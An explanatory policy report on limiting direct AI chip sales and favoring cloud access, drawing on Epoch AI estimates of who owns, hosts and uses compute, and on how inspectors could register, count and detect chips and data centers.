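# Cloud access or chip sales: keeping AI computing power consolidated and trackable

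## What is the choice between selling AI chips and renting out access to them?

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models. An organization can buy these chips, which is a direct sale, or rent chips that stay in someone else's data center and use them over the internet, which is cloud access. Organizations ordinarily choose based on price and convenience. Some researchers want governments to influence the choice, arguing that hardware in a few large buildings is easier to track than hardware scattered among many owners.

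Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, recommends in *The Closing Window* that states limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote remote cloud access as the main way of using them. The hardware would then stay in a small number of large data centers that governments can track, and people who need it could still use it. The recommendation is only two sentences long and doesn't say what counts as a small buyer or which legal power would limit the sales. Barnett cites *Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), which argues that cloud companies should keep records on their customers, check them, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. That argument is about how cloud companies should treat their customers, not whether governments should stop anyone from buying chips, and Heim and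 colleagues present oversight through the cloud as a more precise alternative to export controls on chips.

### Chips, clusters and rented time

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training is the long process that produces the model. Running it, which engineers call inference, happens each time someone asks it a question. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The total depends on how fast the chips are, how many there are, how long they run and how much of their rated speed the program uses. Other things equal, 1,000 chips running for ten days do as much arithmetic as 10,000 chips running for one day. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated performance.

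According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one H100 chip draws 700 watts, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster is a group of chips with fast connections between them, so that they can work on one job. A data center is the building that supplies clusters with electricity, cooling and network links. The number of chips a user needs varies enormously with the task. According to Barnett, training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. The finished model can then run on a few chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act at the training stage, when the equipment is large and hard to hide.

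Data and algorithms are hard for governments to control because they are easy to copy. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons for starting with hardware instead. Large-scale computing is detectable because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of power. Because chips are physical objects, a government can withhold them from particular users. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies make them.

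A rented chip stays in the provider's racks. The customer contracts for a number of chips for a set period, sends over its program and data, and gets the results back. The provider bills by the number of chips and hours, and when the period ends, the chips go to another customer. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service. The renter decides what the chips run, whereas a chatbot's user gets answers from a model that another company chose and installed. Heim and colleagues exclude services built on ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

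Developers rent because large data centers are expensive to build but cheaper to run per chip than small ones. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity being built in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Renting for that long is a lot like owning, except that the provider still controls the data center.

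*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy chips from Nvidia itself, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from small resellers around the world, which get their stock from a handful of large distributors. All of these count as direct sales here, because the user ends up owning and holding the chips. A limit on sales to small buyers would therefore have to apply to the resellers too, or it would miss much of the trade.

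### Who owns, houses, operates and uses the chips

Choosing between selling chips and renting out access involves four questions, which can all have different answers: who owns the chips, where they are, who operates them and who uses them. Three industry terms help keep these questions separate. Hyperscalers are the few largest data center owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Neoclouds are newer and usually smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Colocation means keeping one party's chips in a data center run by another party.

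| Arrangement | Owner | Place | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler at home | The hyperscaler | United States | The hyperscaler | Its own staff, or customers in many countries |
| US hyperscaler abroad | The hyperscaler | Host country | The hyperscaler | Its own staff, or customers in many countries |
| Foreign neocloud with US chips | The neocloud | Outside the United States | The neocloud | Whichever customers it accepts |
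| Colocation | A tenant | The landlord's data center | Landlord runs power and cooling; tenant usually runs the servers | The tenant, or the tenant's customers |
| Purchase for the buyer's own premises | The buyer | The buyer's building | The buyer | The buyer, or anyone the buyer lets in |

Real arrangements combine these simplified cases. For example, a neocloud may put its own chips in a landlord's building and rent them to a company on another continent, which then resells some of the computing time.

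The foreign neocloud is the hardest case for a simple rule because it involves both a chip sale and cloud access: the neocloud buys chips, then rents them out to customers. Whether Barnett's limit would apply depends on whether the neocloud counts as small. Its ownership can matter too. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that new US license requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia, exclude qualifying buyers with US headquarters. A US hyperscaler and a local neocloud in Kuala Lumpur could therefore fall under different rules.

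Colocation lets people own chips without housing them themselves. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is built on this arrangement. Owners could retain their chips and continue using them for permitted work, provided the chips were in facilities that met security and monitoring requirements. Governments might buy some chips, or offer inducements such as cheap electricity to owners who move theirs into these facilities. This would achieve consolidation, the gathering of AI chips into a small number of large facilities, without requiring anyone to become a renter.

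That weakens the case for restricting sales. If the aim is to know where the chips are, a rule about where they may be housed would achieve that and still let small buyers own them. Renting does have one advantage over colocation, because cloud customers own no chips to take away when their contract ends. Colocation customers have a reason to ask for their chips back when the lease ends, and the data center will return them unless a rule forbids it.

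When a hyperscaler trains its own models, there is no outside customer to check. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in this case, so that a company cannot avoid them by labeling its use internal. Otherwise, some of the largest users of AI chips would remain outside the oversight even if everyone else moved to the cloud.

### Tracking the hardware and tracking its use

Someone can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing, so Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks into three kinds. Some establish whether chips remain where the license allows, some establish who has acquired or rented them, and some look at whether anyone is using them for a forbidden purpose. Most of what follows groups the last two under "use".

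The tools barely overlap. Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is after sale. It can work by timing how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known address. The delay gives information only about the chip's distance from the server, not about whether the chip is predicting the weather or training a weapons model. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it, can expose a shell company before a sale, but they cannot show that the chips stayed where the customer said they would. KYC checks therefore do not by themselves catch diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that the license or the law does not allow.

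Tan describes two rentals in which the chips' location was known but the user was a company that the US government wants to keep away from them. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a data center in Indonesia. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Neither rental required smuggling, and an inspector who checked the chips in either building against the paperwork could have found all of them in place.

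The opposite combination is also possible. A small neocloud might carefully check each customer's identity and log every hour of use, but have chips that it got through several resellers and that no government has a record of. If it went bankrupt, its customer files wouldn't help anyone find out where the servers went.

Of the arrangements in the table, the hyperscaler at home offers the best prospects on both counts, though its oversight of use is only potential. Tan notes that cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor what their customers run but generally say they don't. A colocation landlord knows which racks are in the building and how much power they draw, but may know nothing about the people who rent computing time from a tenant. When chips are on the buyer's own premises, an outsider has to rely on what the seller learned at the time of sale, unless the chips report their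 location or someone visits the site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating compute and verifying its use as separate goals. In its sequence, inspectors first find the chips, then work out which facilities could support a large training run, and only then check what those facilities are doing. This sequence is the best argument for caring about where chips are, even when the real worry is how they are used. Barnett's proposal mainly helps inspectors find the chips. It also allows for oversight of use, since a cloud company stands between the chips and the user, but someone still has to give that company duties and enforce them.

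### Two reasons for wanting trackable hardware

People arrive at this subject from two directions, and they do not always want the same thing.

Many of them want to enforce export controls against rivals of the United States, chiefly China. This is the official position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs those controls. When BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access in November, it said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Avellar and Grunewald share the aim and regard the controls as an indispensable way for the United States to shape the course of frontier AI.

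People who agree on the aim still disagree about renting. Tan reports that Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored a bill to bring remote access under export law, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) starts from the same aim and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that renting to China would preserve an American advantage that selling gives away. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised BIS against a blanket ban, partly because a provider can cut off a renter at any time, while no one can switch off a chip that has already shipped. The two sides disagree about whether the leverage Washington gains from being able to end access outweighs the progress China makes while it has that access.

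Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, because they may one day conclude that further development is too dangerous and by then may have lost the means to stop it. The regime Barnett has in mind would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, restrict some research, and let countries verify one another's compliance. Barnett says the steps recommended for now are meant to keep a halt possible at fairly low cost, not to impose one. Barnett concedes that such measures are less useful to a government content with lower assurance, such as one that relies on legal liability or on companies' own reports.

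Scher and colleagues, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop the advance toward AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Interest in locating chips extends well beyond that institute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry of chip locations. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and just one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

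A supporter of one aim can reject the other without contradiction. If an American firm keeps an unrecorded cluster in an Ohio warehouse, export control barely applies because no chips have crossed a border, but for Barnett's purposes it is an untracked cluster like any other. If a Chinese company rents chips in a closely monitored data center in Virginia, Lawler would see a hole in the controls, while someone planning for restraint might be fairly content because the chips are on record and inspectors can reach them. The two camps also disagree about the American lead in AI. Export controls exist in large part to protect it, while Scher and colleagues list giving it up among the drawbacks of their agreement.

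The two groups can still work together to some extent. Barnett asks for stricter enforcement of export controls, because smuggled chips are the hardest to find later. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that checks developed for exports could one day be used to monitor an international agreement.

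## How concentrated is AI computing power today?

Most of the world's AI chips already belong to a few companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI hardware and models, estimates that the five US hyperscalers own over 70% of global AI compute. Epoch AI puts their share at 71% in the last quarter of 2025, the latest figure available as of late November 2026, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs.

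Steering users toward the cloud would therefore reinforce an existing market trend. But the 71% figure covers only who owns the chips, and the figures for where the chips are and who uses them look rather different.

### How Epoch estimates who owns what

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch mostly relies on financial data. It uses each chipmaker's revenue and typical prices to estimate roughly how many chips were sold, then estimates how many went to each buyer.

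For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch AI relies on the company's statements to investors that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half is split. For 2025, Epoch assigns about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle. It checks the results against capital spending. For example, if Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia's products while expanding its AI work. Epoch found that implausible and raised the share.

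Large buyers also pay about 5 to 10% less per server. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. When *h* is one half, this ratio is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch scales up the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

The rules for other chips are cruder. Epoch assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon and every Huawei chip to China. Assigning every TPU to Google was reasonable through 2025 but is becoming less accurate, because Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, planned to start selling them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. The figures for AMD's chips rely on estimates from 2024, and Epoch leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Nvidia records a sale when a server builder receives the chips, which can be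 months before anyone switches them on.

In an earlier post, Epoch AI estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The size of the revision suggests that the 71% figure is accurate to within several percentage points. Both estimates show a rise since early 2024.

### What the other 29% consists of

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With 71% held by the hyperscalers, that leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. Epoch's January 2026 estimate of more than 15 million, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, would leave a little over 4 million. But the Nvidia data behind that estimate ran only to October 2025, while the 71% is for the end of the year.

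Some of it has known owners. Epoch puts Chinese companies' official purchases at just over 5% of the world total, and Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a *New York Times* figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents. The other named holders are CoreWeave, the largest neocloud; xAI, an AI developer now part of SpaceX; and the carmaker Tesla.

| Holder outside the five hyperscalers | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Where the figure comes from |
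|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.16 million | Sales estimates |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Company filings on chips and power |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its two Memphis data centers |
| Tesla | 0.12 million (September) | Company statement |
| Everyone else | About 3.1 million | Subtraction |

A separate calculation gives about the same figure as the last row. Nvidia chips make up 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Taipei Times (2026), or about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cannot assign roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, about 3 million H100-equivalents, to a particular owner.

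That row includes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates smuggling for 2024 and 2025 at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so it could account for between a tenth and half of the row. The rest belongs to neoclouds, national computing projects, research laboratories and companies that want their own machines. Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the unassigned Nvidia compute, but it knows of no full breakdown.

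CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 hold less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents in total. Over 2 million would then belong to smaller neoclouds, neoclouds in other regions and everyone else in the row. That is the best available guess at the size of the pool that Barnett's "small buyers" come from, and it is an upper limit, since some of these owners are governments' favored contractors with large sites. Even so, 2 million H100s would be enough for twenty large training runs of 100,000 chips each, if anyone could bring the chips together.

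### Which countries host the chips

Epoch's ownership data don't show where chips are located, and US hyperscalers often build abroad. In October 2026, Epoch published separate estimates of chip location based on customs records. The method works because chipmakers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade records show where the chips go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

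The American share of new AI compute is growing. It was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the Epoch data. China got 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

Counting data centers or their electricity understates the United States' lead over China in AI compute. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) reports figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis of 56 gigawatts of operating data center capacity in the United States and 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. Epoch's ratio for AI compute is seven to one.

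A country's share of compute also doesn't show how many sites its chips occupy. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports on Epoch's list of more than 60 of the largest AI data centers, three of them in China. The listed sites have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, which Liang gives as 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. But some of the sites were still under construction, and the list covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, so the 27% figure doesn't measure the share of chips in large facilities. That share is probably much higher, because much of the hyperscalers' compute is in large data centers that Epoch has not yet cataloged.

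### Who uses the chips

The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. The median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for xAI. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among its own laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search.

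Together, the five developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how long new chips take to install. If the delay averages three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it averages six months, 12 million were running and they used half. Some of the rest went to smaller developers, businesses that run openly published models, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

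OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They are the largest customers for AI compute outside the hyperscalers, and they already rely on the cloud without a government requirement, so a limit on chip sales to small buyers would not affect them. Chips can also get a new user without being moved. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Epoch would still list those chips under xAI.

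The three measures give different pictures of China's share. Chinese companies officially own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, while the country hosts about 10% of what chipmakers have supplied since 2022. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 these rentals supplied about a fifth of all the compute available to China, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled and rented chips as well as official purchases and domestic production, but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

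### What gathers chips together and what spreads them

The most obvious cause of consolidation is cost. Epoch expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and few companies can spend at that scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

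Power on that scale is available in relatively few places. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has 89 data centers operating or planned, which Világgazdaság attributes largely to cheap electricity. Power there costs 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.80 in Beijing. But cheap power draws many owners to the same region, so it concentrates data centers geographically more than it concentrates their ownership.

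Networking favors large clusters for large training runs, and its effect on running finished models is smaller in scale but still strong. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, Li's measure includes memory and the speed of data exchange between chips, where Nvidia's newer systems are far ahead. This is a reason to buy chips in well-connected systems, but medium-sized companies can do that too, so it doesn't by itself favor hyperscalers.

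Governments are among those making AI computing power less concentrated. Computing projects supported by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", made up about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia says these customers come mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Private companies, many of them neoclouds, own most of the projects. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the United States to keep its lead but notes large planned expansions in Asia and the Middle East.

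Neoclouds have grown very fast. CoreWeave, for example, went from 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later. This growth spreads ownership beyond the hyperscalers, but CoreWeave is itself a large owner, and the data centers that house its chips together draw hundreds of megawatts.

Chipmakers have a commercial interest in selling to more customers. Nvidia told investors that buyers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its figure for the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales that quarter to 53%. Epoch AI also reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. The hyperscalers' share of computing power will rise if Google keeps these chips and fall if Anthropic buys a large part of them, although the chips may still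 be housed in equally large data centers.

### Can the scattered stock grow while its share shrinks?

Barnett argues that the share of chips outside large data centers can fall even as the number of such chips rises. Nobody has published historical counts of these chips, so the claim can only be tested indirectly, using data on who owns chips.

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Counting back seven quarters at that rate from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives about 2.5 million in early 2024. The hyperscalers then owned 63%, which left about 0.9 million for everyone else. By the end of 2025, everyone else's holdings had grown roughly sixfold to 5.8 million, but their share had dropped from 37% to 29%.

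Much of that growth went to xAI, CoreWeave and Chinese companies, which are not small buyers. Owners not named at either date held about 0.6 million in early 2024 and 3.1 million at the end of 2025. Their share fell from about a quarter to less than a sixth, but their compute grew about fivefold. The starting figure is rough, but no plausible correction would turn such a large rise into a fall.

Two features of the data make Barnett's claim look somewhat stronger than it is. Epoch adds up sales without subtracting scrapped chips, so the total outside the hyperscalers could hardly have fallen. Compute measured in H100-equivalents also grows faster than the number of chips, because each generation is more powerful. The Blackwell chips in one large Texas data center count as about 2.5 H100s each. Even if all the compute that the unnamed owners added came from chips that powerful, they would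 have gained about a million chips.

It would also be hard to stop the rise in compute held outside the five hyperscalers through market share alone. When the world's stock triples in a year, the outsiders' share has to fall by two-thirds, from 29% to under 10%, just to keep their compute constant. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch's figures imply about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Li's 2.6-fold growth would bring that to about 31 million in mid-2026. The hyperscalers' share would have had to rise from 71% to 81% in six months for outsiders to hold no more than the 5.8 million they had at the end of 2025.

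## Why are a few large data centers easier to track than many small owners?

The 5.8 million H100-equivalents outside the five hyperscalers would fill about 60 buildings at 100,000 chips each, or 58,000 buildings at 100 chips each. Keeping a list of serial numbers takes about as much work either way, but checking the list takes more work when there are more buildings, because someone has to visit each one. Outsiders would also have very little to notice at a small site that was never listed.

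### From the sales record to the scrap heap

Tracking begins with sales, because an inspector checking that chips are where they belong needs a list of which chips belong there. Avellar and Grunewald describe an auditor first checking that the export license, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use agree on the parties, the quantity and the destination. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading that travels with the shipment, and the receiving warehouse's log. If the license covers 2,000 chips and the warehouse logged 1,800, someone has to account for the other 200.

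That works well enough when a manufacturer ships to one big customer. A chip that passes through three resellers leaves records at three companies, perhaps in three countries, and Avellar and Grunewald don't think anyone could follow every chip that way. Sellers have limited reason to try. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for a later resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they can't ignore warning signs. Smugglers can also forge documents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at each point. The last recorded holder would be accountable for a missing chip, so every company would have a reason to be careful about the next buyer.

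Next, the owner declares the site's address, the number and type of chips there, and their serial numbers. Officials compare this with what the sellers reported and look for chips that appear in a sales record but in nobody's declaration. Few owners have to declare anything like this today. BIS's files show what companies have shipped, not what is in the racks now, and its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. But data centers that BIS has approved in advance as buyers must keep such logs and report twice a year.

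Inspectors then count the chips. Before the visit, the operator sends them a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will show them around. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random, find those chips and compare them with the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing, so that nobody has time to arrange a cover-up.

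A serial number on a sticker proves little. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels to replace machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check that the equipment runs. Better still, they can verify a powered-on chip's identity using the cryptographic key built into it.

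A count shows only where the chips were that day. If visits are too rare to catch chips leaving, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and controls at the building's perimeter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers usually have security cameras already, so a large site would need to add little. A laboratory with a few servers in a back room would probably have to install everything. Inspectors could also visit by live video, though the operator could fake it, and software that reports a chip's location could cover the time between visits.

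Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that would suit small owners better. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that arrives on time was very likely in the country when the request went out. This would require a central registry of chips and owners, and embassy staff who can recognize a swapped serial number.

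Finally, a tracking system has to account for chips that break. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, operators of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is a small sample, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and its owner could explain a missing chip by claiming it had broken. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until an inspector certifies its destruction, and would ban unauthorized salvage of its parts. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere.

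### One million chips, housed two ways

Suppose a hypothetical country has 1 million chips and a complete register of them. The chips could be split among ten sites with 100,000 each or 10,000 owners with 100 each.

If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips listed at one large site are gone, or 1%. With 300 random checks, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Finding one missing chip is enough, because the inspectors are already in the building and can count everything else in it.

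Now suppose 1% of the small owners, 100 in all, have sold all their chips, for a total of 10,000 chips. If inspectors visit 200 owners chosen at random, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 sellers. But on average they will find only two, and what they learn from those two might not lead them to the other 98. To catch 95 of the 100 through random visits, inspectors would have to visit about 9,500 of the 10,000 owners.

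The comparison isn't quite even, because ten times as many chips are missing in the second case. If all ten large sites had a 1% gap, the loss would be the same 10,000 chips. Ten visits, with 300 checks at each, should then expose nine or ten of the sites.

Large data centers are easier to track because inspectors travel less to discover missing chips and can do more with what they discover. Sampling works equally well for large and small owners. If inspectors drew 300 serial numbers from the national register, they would have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of all chips were gone, whoever held them. With small owners, though, those 300 chips would be at nearly 300 addresses. Inspectors could avoid the trips by asking owners to mail in the chips, but each request would still test only the owner who received it.

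Small sites also need more checking in proportion to their size. If one chip in a group of 100 is missing, inspectors have to check 95 for a 95% chance of noticing. Doing that for all 10,000 owners would take 950,000 checks, compared with 3,000 for the ten large sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, monitors just over 700 facilities. Ten data centers would add little to that workload, while 10,000 owners would require a new inspectorate with more than ten times as many sites to visit as the IAEA has.

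The checks in this example depend on up-to-date records. If a large site replaced 0.45% of its chips in a year and nobody updated the list, 300 checks would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one "missing" chip, even if the site were honest. The checks can also overlook small losses. If 100 chips are missing from a site of 100,000, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. A large site could therefore lose as many chips as a small owner has and still have a fair chance of passing the count, which is why the cameras and guarded exits matter.

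### What outsiders can see

All of this assumes the register is complete. Finding undeclared chips takes other evidence, and large sites produce much more of it. They need a large electricity supply, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. *How to Catch a GPU* works out what would still be detectable as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power draw | Cooling | Where else similar cooling is found |
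|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling equipment is the best of these signs because it has to be outdoors. 10,000 H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square meters, about the floor area of a supermarket. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small looks odd. An installation of 1,000 chips doesn't stand out in this way, and one of 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning units.

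Analysts already use these signs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers noticed newly cleared land in Madison County, Mississippi, compared the new buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and concluded that the site was another Amazon data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the researchers combine satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images are a useful independent check because permits and companies' own publications aren't enough by themselves.

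*How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest detectable data center at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate relies on a test of image-recognition software by Joshua Clymer, which identified every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. That is a single test with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Knowing where to point the satellite is also harder than recognizing a data center in a picture. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites below 100 MW may escape its search because no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Sites with tens of thousands of chips could therefore go unnoticed for a while, even in the United States and even if nobody is hiding them. Even for known sites, Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can be too high or too low by a factor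 of two.

Electricity records are also better for finding large data centers than small ones. A data center runs day and night at a nearly constant load, unlike most offices and shops. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. Such inspections are feasible for the largest sites, since a 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. But a load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses.

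Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips from the factory and not count on finding secret data centers. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and think a government could hide that without much trouble. Their argument is convincing for small sites, and it makes sales records more important there. But small sites are also the most likely to have chips that came through resellers, so their records tend to be the worst.

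### The plan to move small clusters

The most detailed plan for consolidation is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Its central rule requires any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer may keep them anywhere, as long as they don't link them with other chips or move them to avoid monitoring.

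Each country would have to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list locations, serial numbers and the connections between chips. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the transfer. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to combine them.

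What happens to a cluster depends on its size:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Treatment | Target for registering |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Stays in place, with monitoring and security added | Day 1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Monitored; no general rule on moving | Day 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moves to a monitored facility | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Moves to a monitored facility | Year 2 |
| 16 or fewer | May stay where it is | None |

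A large data center could continue its ordinary work while inspectors installed cameras and seals. If the site couldn't be made secure, it would have to transfer its chips to another data center.

Inspectors would start with the largest clusters because these could reach a forbidden amount of training soonest and are also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. On that assumption, inspectors would be monitoring most of the world's chips within days, although they would not yet have reached most of the clusters.

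The text of the agreement gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest. The longer period seems more realistic, because satellites and power meters would be of little use in finding the owners of such small clusters. Officials would have to rely on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations.

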